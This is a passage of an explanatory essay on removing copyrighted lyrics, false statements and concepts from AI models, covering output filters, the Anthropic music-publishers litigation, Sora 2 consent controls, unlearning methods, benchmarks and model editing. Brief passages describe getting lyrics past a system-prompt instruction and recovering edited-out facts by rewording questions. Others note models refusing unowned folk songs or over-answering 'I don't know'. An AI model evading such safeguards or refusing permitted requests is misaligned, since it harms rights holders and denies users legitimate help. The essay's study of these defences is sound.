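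A cheaper measure, though not strictly an output filter, is to tell the model not to reproduce song lyrics in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's message. This takes minutes, needs no list, and can cover a translation or a lyric in capitals, because a capable model can identify both as the song. But nothing enforces the instruction. A user who claims to have written the song, or asks for it two lines at a time, may get it anyway, and a cautious model may refuse to recite a folk song that nobody owns. A provider can add a matching filter to catch lyrics that the model still outputs.

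### What Anthropic agreed to do

The music publishers suing Anthropic have obtained a court-enforceable promise about output filters. They had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is going on, and the two sides settled part of that request. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), dated 2 January, Anthropic will keep its existing "guardrails" against infringing outputs and apply similar ones to new models and products. It can change them as long as they don't become materially less effective.

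The agreement also sets up a small notice procedure. While the case lasts, the publishers can write to Anthropic whenever they find that lyrics are getting through. Anthropic must investigate, then either explain in writing when and how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can then go to the judge. This procedure offers more than the songwriter gets under the European code, because it is backed by a court, but only the companies in the lawsuit can use it. The agreement doesn't specify how the guardrails work or how many lyrics they may miss, so it would be hard to prove that a change had made them materially worse.

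The publishers also asked the court to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics, but Judge Eumi Lee refused on 25 March 2025. Li's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* recounts that the publishers hadn't said how many songs the order would cover or how Anthropic could tell whether it was complying. The judge found that the reputational damage they described came largely from Claude's outputs, which the agreement had already dealt with. The publishers also hadn't shown that money couldn't make up for any harm to their market.

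The filter weakened the case for a stronger remedy, at least for now. That favours filtering if one thinks the outputs were the real harm, but it also gives other publishers a reason to be wary of accepting a filter. The refusal concerned only temporary relief, however, and the publishers had said they weren't asking Anthropic to retrain existing models, so a final judgment could go further.

A filter can also count against the company that built it. In October 2025, Judge Lee let music publishers pursue claims against Anthropic over infringement by Claude's users, partly because the guardrails suggested that Anthropic could have known about it (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*). A company might conclude that it's safer not to check for infringement. The court may never settle the point, since Anthropic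 says the publishers dropped those claims in April 2026 (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

The two sides still disagree about the filter's history. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that Claude gave exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs in the case when their investigators asked directly, and they describe dozens of indirect requests that produced lyrics. They say Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replies that it has long had guardrails and later strengthened them, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs. If the publishers are right about the dates, some of their examples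 may predate the present filter, and those examples would not establish how well it works today. The judge heard arguments in October 2026 and had not ruled by the end of that month.

### Consent controls in Sora 2

Sora 2, the video generator OpenAI launched with a social app on 30 September 2025, let people register their likeness as a "cameo". When someone used a cameo, the app notified the person shown, who could approve the use or delete the video, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Owners of films and characters had no such control at launch and had to ask for removal.

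Both halves ran into trouble within weeks. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that the actor Bryan Cranston found users had made videos of him, although OpenAI's policy required a performer's consent. Hollywood studios complained that videos of their characters were spreading. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR (2025) that rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a switch from opt-out to opt-in, and the company restricted videos of Martin Luther King, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes*. On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies announced they would work together on stronger guardrails. OpenAI also promised to answer complaints quickly.

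Crabtree-Ireland's objection applies to any filter that waits for a complaint. A provider can answer it by blocking first and asking for permission afterwards, which is easier to do in a filter than in the weights. But Cranston's case shows that an opt-in policy depends on how well the software recognises the person. A system can easily check a registered cameo, but noticing that a video made from a written description looks like a particular actor is much harder, especially if the actor never registered.

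The stronger controls weren't in place long enough to resolve much. AP (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was closing the Sora app, and it shut on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September.

### Models that anyone can download

Once the company publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce filtering, because anyone who downloads them can leave the filter out. Businesses that run a downloaded model for their own customers can still install filters, and the songwriter could write to each of them, much as one would write to web hosts. That approach would not work for copies on private computers.

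This makes the European code's equal treatment of open models rather demanding, because a company that publishes its weights must first build any lasting safeguard into them.

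## The case for fine-tuning and unlearning

Changing the weights is the only lasting protection for a published model, but supporters of this remedy would use it on closed chatbots too. They argue that the fault lies in the weights, because training can store a lyric there, and a filter then has to catch it in every answer. A change to the weights is included in every copy that someone downloads and every product that a business builds on the model. In principle, it also stops the model from producing a French translation of the lyric, which a word-matching filter would miss.

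On its web page for *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, puts the contrast in strong terms: existing safeguards teach a model to suppress or refuse dangerous knowledge, whereas unlearning removes it altogether. (It had weapons in mind, and whether the knowledge really goes is disputed.)

The other half of the argument is that unlearning takes far less computing time than retraining. Meta used more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to train the model Llama 2 7B. In 2023, two Microsoft researchers used about one GPU-hour to make it unlearn the Harry Potter books.

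### The Harry Potter experiment

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) first explain the failure of the obvious method, which is to train the model on the books again but penalise it each time it predicts the next word correctly. Suppose the text has Harry introduce himself with "My name is". A model can predict that the next word is "Harry" without having read the books, so the penalty mostly damages its knowledge of how people introduce themselves. And if the penalty makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model will switch to "Hermione".

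In "Who's Harry Potter?", Eldan and Russinovich needed to estimate what a model never trained on the Harry Potter books would predict for each word in them. They did this in two ways. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which words the copy rated higher than the original did, since those words were probably specific to Harry Potter. They also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and phrases with bland substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and recorded how the original model continued the text with those substitutes in place. Then they fine-tuned the model on the real text, with the bland continuations as the correct answers.

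After 120 training steps, the probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" had fallen from 22% to zero. Its score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on seven standard tests each fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

After unlearning, the model still named Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and still produced the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. The researchers published the model and invited people to find other traces of the books. One reply, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), describes the removal in its subtitle as "harder than reported". The model had also lost knowledge it should have kept. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), it answers that there is no book series called Harry Potter, and that J.K. Rowling didn't write it. No copyright owner is entitled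 to have a model deny these facts, and few would want it to.

### Teaching a model to decline

The simplest change to the weights is refusal training. The provider writes a set of requests for the lyric, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs together with some ordinary text. This raises the probability of a refusal but does not directly change the probability that the model will continue the lyric once it has begun.

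A model trained to refuse requests for a song may still supply the third line if a user types the first two, because that prompt doesn't resemble the refusal examples. Refusals also spread to unrelated questions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models trained to answer "I don't know" about some topics tended to give that answer to common-sense questions too.

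### Running the training backwards

Most unlearning methods act on the probability of the text itself. They need a forget set, the data the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the data it should keep. Below, p(x) is the probability the model gives to a passage x, and training always minimizes the quantity L.

Gradient ascent is the crude penalty that Eldan and Russinovich rejected:

L = average of log p(x) over the forget set

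Ordinary training raises log p(x), and gradient ascent lowers it. But log p(x) has no minimum. It falls toward minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so training can always lower it further. Long after the model has lost the lyric, each step can still change the model about as much as the first did, and the damage spreads to everything else. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse, and models that go through it often end up writing gibberish. In their smallest test, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then got rapidly worse.

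Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set:

L = average of log p(x) over the forget set − average of log p(x) over the retain set

The second term is the ordinary training loss on text the model should keep (the retain set), so each step makes the lyric less likely while keeping other text likely. A common variant replaces this second term with a measure of how far the model's predictions on the retain set have drifted from the original model's. Either version limits the damage, but the first term can still decrease without limit.

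Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the first term. If p₀(x) is the probability that the original model gave to the passage, then

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p(x)/p₀(x))ᵝ) over the forget set

where β is a small positive number that the provider chooses. This quantity can't go below zero. In effect, NPO takes the gradient ascent step for each passage and multiplies it by a weight, 2pᵝ/(pᵝ + p₀ᵝ). At the start p equals p₀ and the weight is 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. As the passage becomes less likely, the weight shrinks towards zero and the pushing fades out. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a very simple kind of model, that gradient ascent drifts away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO drifts only with the logarithm of that number.

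The 400-token lyric shows both how the brake works and a weakness in it. Suppose the original model gives every correct token a probability of 0.999, and β is 0.1, a common setting. The weight is 0.82 once training has lowered each token's probability to 0.99, but only 0.03 at 0.9. With each token at 0.9, a system that samples at random would almost never produce the whole lyric, but one that always picks the top-ranked token would still print all of it, because a token with a probability of 90% ranks first. More training can lower the probabilities further, but a provider that stopped here and tested only with random sampling would wrongly conclude that the model could no longer reproduce the lyric.

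In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) also trace problems to the comparison with the original model. They say it can make unlearning look more successful than it is and spread the effort unevenly between passages of different difficulty. Their version, SimNPO, drops the comparison.

NPO was still an improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, using a Llama 2 7B model trained on all of them. When they tried to remove 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term kept the model useful while making its answers statistically hard to tell from those of a reference model retrained without those authors. Surprisingly, a moderate retain term also improved the forgetting. They guess that it helps the model keep the form of an answer while losing the facts.

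### Scrambling the model's internal signals

Representation misdirection works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The method, usually known as RMU, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a paper on removing knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, sets out the two parts of the formula. With a number α to balance them, they combine as

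L = average of ‖a′ − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖a′ − a‖² over the retain set

Here a stands for the original model's activations at one chosen layer and a′ for the new model's. The researcher picks a random direction u, keeps it fixed, and multiplies it by a large number c. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards this meaningless target, so the later layers receive noise. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were.

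An early version of the method, which used calculated directions instead of a random one, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a biosecurity quiz from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a newer method that lowers the quiz scores further than RMU and preserves slightly more general knowledge.

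RMU would probably suit a lyric much less well. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) shows that a single token from the forget set can make a model trained with RMU misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. That may be tolerable if the token is part of a virus's name, but lyrics are full of everyday words like "ferry", "seven" and "coat". *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly argues that the method disturbs activations without regard to what they encode.

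### Working through the songwriter's request

A provider that chooses unlearning must first assemble the forget set. The official lyric isn't enough, because the model probably learned the song from fan pages with misheard words, live versions and guitar chords. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates requests about particular passages from requests about an entity, such as a person, for which developers usually compile a set of related texts. The songwriter's request is of the first kind, which is easier to handle.

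Even within the lyric, the provider shouldn't penalise every word, a point that *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) makes in its title. In the invented line "The ferry left at seven with my brother's yellow coat", any English speaker could guess "at" after "left", whereas "yellow" and perhaps "ferry" are memorised.

The retain set should include whatever the change is most likely to damage, such as other songs in the same style and articles about this one. But training on an article that quotes the chorus would teach the model the chorus again. *The WMDP Benchmark* ran into this problem with the harmless biology and computing texts it had collected as retain sets. Its method worked better with text unlike the forget set, so it used Wikipedia articles instead. The songwriter's provider could keep the articles about the song and remove the quotations.

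Deciding when to stop is harder. In theory, the provider stops when the model assigns the lyric the same probability as a model retrained without it would, but a provider that had the retrained model could use that instead. A workable substitute is to collect similar songs released after the model's training and stop once the lyric is about as improbable as those. Unlearning past that point damages the model for no benefit. It can also reveal that the lyric was in the training data, because the model will rate it as far less probable than songs it was never trained on.

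Unlearning also makes it harder for a reviewer to quote two lines of a lyric. A filter can have a minimum length that lets short quotations through, but weights have no such setting, so a method that makes the whole lyric improbable also makes its first two lines improbable. The reviewer can still paste the lines into the prompt and ask about them, unless the provider used a method like RMU and the words themselves now trigger noise.

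Unlearning should preserve facts about the song, including who wrote it, when it came out and what happens in the story, because copyright doesn't cover them. Researchers have measured whether unlearning preserves these facts.

### A direct test of copyright takedown

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the CoTaEval benchmark for a situation almost identical to the songwriter's. A copyright owner supplies a list of texts. The model should stop producing anything too similar to them, but still be able to give the facts they contain, work as well as before on everything else, and answer at about the same speed.

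They used CNN news articles and book chapters to test two ways a system might come to repeat a text. In the first, the text is in the model's weights, which they arranged by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the news articles. In the second, the system has just retrieved the text and put it in the prompt. They used books only for the second because the book task was to summarise a chapter, and a model needs the chapter in its prompt to do that.

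For each of 1,000 blocked articles, they gave the model the opening and compared its continuation with the original on eight measures of similarity, from exact matches to closeness in meaning. From these they calculated a win rate, the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a random article and measure. The win rate only compares methods with each other, so a rate of 66% doesn't mean that the method blocked 66% of copies. The results for memorised news were as follows.

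| Method | Win rate at avoiding similarity (%) | Facts in blocked articles | Facts in other articles | General knowledge | Conversation (out of 10) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takedown | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| Random noise in word choice | 28.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| MemFree filter | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
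| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a limit on drift | 61.4 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

(R-CAD looks up the blocked text while the model is writing and lowers the scores of words that the text makes likely. Its fact scores assume that the lookup doesn't fire. When it does, the score for facts in blocked articles drops to 5.7.)

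No method did well on every measure. The three with the highest win rates all change the model's weights, which supports the case for this remedy, but the model lost between 30% and 61% of its score on facts in the news. The loss was about as large for articles that nobody had asked to block. Refusal training won overall, but it isn't strictly unlearning, and it halved the conversation score. A sentence in the system prompt achieved much of the same benefit without any training and did less harm.

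The size of the losses partly reflects how the researchers chose settings. They tried 25 for each unlearning method and reported the one that reduced similarity most while keeping at least about 40% of the original fact scores. Gradient difference and its drift-limiting variant landed almost exactly at that floor. A provider that wanted to preserve more facts could choose gentler settings and accept more copying. The model was also already weaker before unlearning, because learning the news articles had lowered its general knowledge score from 48.2 to 35.3.

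Wei and colleagues didn't test unlearning on retrieved text, because it can't help there. Results for the other methods varied with the model. On news, the system prompt had a win rate of 59% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only 28% with the 70-billion-parameter version. MemFree reached 63% with the larger model.

They also counted the GPU time needed to find good settings, about 30 GPU-hours per method, and judged it impractical for a provider with frequent requests. That is tiny compared with 184,000 GPU-hours, but it is a lot for one song if the provider could add a line to a blocklist instead.

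CoTaEval didn't include NPO or RMU, so its results don't show how the better methods perform.

### MUSE and the question of what counts as success

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the same summer, did include NPO. It sets six requirements. The model shouldn't reproduce the removed text, answer questions about its contents, or reveal that the text was ever in the training data. It should also keep its other abilities, handle large removals, and handle successive removals.

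The researchers used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, with two 7-billion-parameter models that hadn't seen them. For each collection, they trained one model on all the text and a reference model on everything except the forget set, the text to be unlearned. They then applied eight unlearning methods to the first model. The scores below cover six of those methods and run from 0 to 100. "Copying" measures how much the model's output overlaps with the real continuation of a passage, and the other columns measure correct answers to questions.

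| Model | News: copying | News: removed articles | News: kept articles | Potter: copying | Potter: the books | Potter: fan wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent or NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
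| NPO with a retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO with a limit on drift | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Simplified Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

A copying score of zero is a bad sign, because it means the model has stopped producing sensible text. Any sensible continuation of a news article shares some words with the real one, so even the reference model scores 20.8 on news it has never seen.

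On the Harry Potter books, NPO with a limit on drift came close to the reference model in both copying and knowledge of the plot, but it lost a third of its score on the fan wiki. Some of the harm may come from checking too rarely. The researchers measured the model only after each full pass through the forget set, and on Harry Potter several methods had already overshot by the first check.

MUSE and CoTaEval also define a good result differently. A model that can still answer questions about a removed article fails under MUSE but succeeds under CoTaEval, because facts are free for anyone to use. MUSE's rule makes sense for a medical record, and CoTaEval's is right for a song.

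The last row's result for Harry Potter fails by MUSE's standard but is easily the best in the table by CoTaEval's. Copying falls from 99.8 to 18.0, while knowledge of the books and the wiki hardly changes. Unfortunately, the method doesn't change the original model's weights. This simplified version of Eldan and Russinovich's method trains a second model more heavily on the books, then runs both and steers the output away from text the second is more likely to produce. Anyone who downloaded the original model could run it without the second, just as they could leave out a filter. The method also did much worse on news, where the score for articles the model should have retained fell by about half.

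### What later work has added

Researchers have proposed many methods since, and several, including SimNPO, use MUSE. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) combines erasing knowledge with refusal. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) asks whether developers need to tune each method repeatedly, which was Wei and colleagues' complaint about cost. Both 2026 papers use the same Harry Potter and BBC texts and the same two 7-billion-parameter models as MUSE did in 2024. This makes the methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show a provider how well they would work on a much larger and more capable chatbot.

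The tests are also artificial, which probably makes unlearning look more effective than it is. TOFU, CoTaEval and MUSE all add the material in a short round of fine-tuning just before removing it, whereas a model learns a real hit song from hundreds of pages spread through months of training.

The tests also don't cover everything that copyright protects. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* points out that they mostly measure word-for-word copying, and cites 2025 work in which standard scores overstated the forgetting. A model could pass a test on the original text and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction. This gap is minor for the songwriter but would be serious for a novelist who objects to copied characters.

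### Requests that keep arriving

A provider will get more than one takedown request. Lee and colleagues simulated this by splitting 3.3 million tokens of news into four equal parts and removing them in sequence, each time starting from the model produced by the previous removal. They tested gradient ascent, NPO and the versions with an added retain or drift term. The models' scores on articles they should have kept tended to fall significantly as the number of requests grew.

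Each of those four requests was about the size of 2,000 song lyrics, assuming an average of 400 tokens per song. At that length, the 499 songs in the publishers' first case against Anthropic would be roughly a quarter of one request. The more than 20,000 songs in the later claims would total about 8 million tokens, more than twice the size of all four requests combined.

The provider could avoid stacking changes by returning to the original weights each time and removing everything requested so far at once. But the forget set would then grow with every round, and Lee and colleagues found that larger forget sets also did more damage. Handling requests in monthly batches would at least limit the number of rounds, and an output filter could block each new song in the meantime. With NPO, ten passes through one of the four parts would take less than 20 minutes on the eight GPUs that Lee and colleagues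 used, so computing time isn't the obstacle for a model of that size.

Restarting from the original weights also makes it easier to reverse a removal if the request turns out to be false. A provider that has applied twenty removals in sequence can't undo the third without redoing the seventeen that followed. If it starts from the original weights each month instead, it can leave the disputed song out of the next forget set. This requires keeping a copy of the original model, which still contains every lyric.

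## The case for editing facts and erasing concepts

Many removal requests cover much less than a set of song lyrics. The accountant a chatbot falsely calls a convicted fraudster wants one statement changed. An actor may want an image generator to stop drawing one face, and a studio may want it to stop drawing one cartoon mouse. Supporters of editing argue that the remedy should be about as small as the request. An edit changes one or a few of the model's matrices by a calculated amount, often within seconds. It needs only a name, a question and a replacement answer, so it can work on a false statement that has no forget set.

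### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Two popular methods for text are ROME (rank-one model editing) and its successor MEMIT. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed ROME after using a method called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal signals as it answered "Seattle". They then reran the prompt with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one of the original signals each time, and noted which ones brought "Seattle" back.

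Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single signal in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward modules, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when it processes the end of the subject's name.

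### Rewriting one value

ROME treats a matrix W in one of these modules as a store of keys and values. A key k is a list of numbers that represents a name, and a value v is a list of numbers that represents the information the model retrieves for that name. Multiplying W by k gives v.

Call the accountant Nora Feldwick, and suppose the model completes "Nora Feldwick's criminal record contains" with "fraud". The provider wants it to answer "nothing". To find her key, k\*, the software runs her name through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the signals at the last token of the name. To find the new value, v\*, it searches for a list of numbers that makes "nothing" a very likely answer when it replaces the module's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Nora Feldwick is a" close to what it was, so that she remains an accountant. The new matrix is

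W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, estimated from Wikipedia. Of all the matrices that return v\* for Feldwick's key, this one changes the values for other keys least overall. The method is called "rank-one" because the added part is a single column multiplied by a single row.

The formula also shows who else the edit affects. For any other key k, the module's output moves by a fraction r of the change made for Feldwick:

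r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Suppose for simplicity that keys have only two numbers and that C drops out of the formula. If Feldwick's key is (1, 0), a name with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, while a name with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change made to Feldwick's. Real keys have thousands of numbers, but the principle is the same.

The edit could therefore also affect people who share all or part of Feldwick's name. The key comes from the last token of the name, so her brother's key may well be similar. A second Nora Feldwick would have almost exactly the same key, and if she had committed fraud, the edit would clear her too.

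### Testing the correction

The provider should first test the edit with other wordings. In tests on 7,500 facts with GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for every edited statement and for 96.4% of paraphrases. But the new answer's average lead over the old one fell from 98 percentage points on the original wording to 63 on the paraphrases.

Meng and colleagues also checked whether the edit affected neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true. In Feldwick's case, these are people who did commit fraud, and the edit shouldn't clear them. The model favoured the right answer for 78.1% of neighbours before editing and 75.4% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered this to 40.4%, which is a strong argument for calculating the change instead.

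Related facts are harder to correct. If a chatbot has invented a whole story about Feldwick, it may still say after an edit that she lost her licence or describe her time in prison. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ROME on events, using newer models. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single edit raised the score on questions about the edited event's consequences from 7.1 to only 17.4 out of 100. The score for knowledge that should have stayed the same fell from 56.7 to 23.4, far worse damage than in the original tests.

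An edit can also cause a model to make up new details. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. A model edited to state that Feldwick's record is clean might add that a jury acquitted her, and readers would still think she had stood trial.

The reversed question needs a separate edit. ROME changes what the model retrieves when it processes Feldwick's name, but the prompt "The accountant who went to prison for fraud is" doesn't contain her name until the model supplies it. The second edit also needs a replacement answer. "I don't know" would be safer than another accountant's name, which could defame that person.

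A provider can also test an edit by asking the model whether the statement is true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that the usual tests neglect negative cases, so a shortcut can pass for a real change in the model's stored information. A model might learn to output "nothing" after Feldwick's name but still give its old answer to "True or false: Nora Feldwick committed fraud?" The paper proposes true-or-false questions of this kind, and a provider could easily add them before telling Feldwick that it has fixed the problem.

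### Whether the old answer survives

If ROME worked by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where causal tracing locates that fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and found almost no connection between where tracing located a fact and where edits worked best. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits to layer 6 nearly always succeeded, even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere. This suggests that an edit often overrides the old answer without erasing it.

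Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested whether an attacker could recover facts that had been edited out of a model. They used ROME to make GPT-J give a meaningless reply in place of a fact it knew, then allowed the attacker 20 guesses. The guesses included the fact up to 38% of the time when the attacker had access to the model's internal signals, and up to 29% of the time when the attacker could only reword the question. A defence aimed at the internal signals cut the 38% to 2.4% but barely reduced the success of reworded questions. All the answers were single tokens, such as "Spain", and 20 guesses cover a good share of the world's countries, so a long secret would probably be harder to recover.

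These results matter less for Feldwick than for someone trying to keep a fact secret. Anyone who has to extract a false statement from a model's internal signals is unlikely to believe it, and an ordinary user asks a question once or twice, not 20 times. But if the fact is the home address of a woman in hiding, a list of 20 candidates that includes it could be enough to find her.

### Many corrections in one model

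Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT to make thousands of edits at once. It spreads each change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), with each layer supplying a roughly equal part. In each layer it adds to the matrix

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where K now holds the keys for all the edited names, R holds the gaps between the values the provider wants and the current ones, and C again stands for ordinary text, scaled to set how strongly the method protects it. ROME forces the matrix to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts small errors on each fact so that it can fit them all.

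With 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT made the new answer more probable for 98.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of paraphrases. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored only about 50% on all three measures. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours, or less than three seconds per fact.

But a provider wouldn't receive 10,000 requests on the same day, and edits made one after another do more damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that successive ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-J steadily harmed neighbouring facts and undid earlier edits, although MEMIT lost just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

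Newer methods hold up over more edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) describes one that came first or second on nearly every measure after 2,000 edits. But *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing* found that every method it tested declined in the long run. Making several corrections about the same person is especially difficult. A method designed for that case in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) scored 67.3% on Llama 3.1 8B after 20 successive edits and 59.2% after 40. Models that handle images as well as text do worse. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), their accuracy dropped sharply by 50 edits.

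The usual tests of an edit can miss severe damage to the model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of them, run with their published settings, fell to the level of random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while passing every check on the edits.

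Gentler settings left the MMLU score intact, but the model became worse at choosing which retrieved documents to rely on, even for facts that Anand hadn't edited. On Anand's measure, the differences in how much it relied on a document over the facts stored in its weights shrank by 36%. This would be a serious side effect in a chatbot that searches the web, because correcting a thousand people's records could make its answers about everyone else less reliable. As with unlearning, applying the edits to the original weights in monthly batches would reduce the risk, and MEMIT can make all the corrections at once. The provider should also run general tests afterwards.

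### Why a lyric is a poor fit

ROME and MEMIT edit facts that have a subject, a relation and an answer, and a lyric doesn't have that form. The model predicts each of the lyric's 400 or so tokens from the words before it, and few depend on a name. A provider could edit what the model produces after the song's title, so that it no longer recites the song on request. But, as with refusal training, a user who typed the second line would probably still get the third. Blocking every continuation would take hundreds of edits attached to ordinary words, and successive edits damage the model. A filter or unlearning is a better choice for the songwriter.

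### Erasing a concept from an image model

Most image generators in this research are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture appears. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image x, and the prompt c influences that prediction.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used this to train a model away from a concept without any pictures of it. Their method, erased stable diffusion (ESD), keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to predict

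ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

whenever the prompt contains the concept. Here ε(x) is the frozen model's prediction with no prompt, ε(x, c) is its prediction for "Mickey Mouse", say, and η sets the strength. The part in brackets is what the name adds, and the method subtracts it. If one number in the prediction is 0.30 with no prompt and 0.50 with "Mickey Mouse", the new target at η = 1 is 0.10. The name now pushes the picture away from Mickey.

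One version of ESD changes only the cross-attention weights, which connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. It removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles mostly intact. The other version changes the rest of the network's weights, so it also works on prompts that don't mention the concept, but it removes traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. A living artist whose name people type into prompts would probably want the first version. A studio may need something stronger, since users can describe Mickey without naming him.

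The researchers tested the first version on the styles of five modern artists and artworks. In a small study, thirteen people compared pictures with an artist's real work and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the same artist had made both. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly more than real work by similar artists (3.16), and the average fell to 1.12 after erasure. The paper also describes a variant that erases a single artwork.

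Unified concept editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, needs no training and takes less than a minute. It applies the same kind of calculation as MEMIT to the cross-attention weights. The provider lists concepts to erase, each with a harmless substitute, and concepts to keep. With W₀ as the old matrix, the method finds the W that minimises

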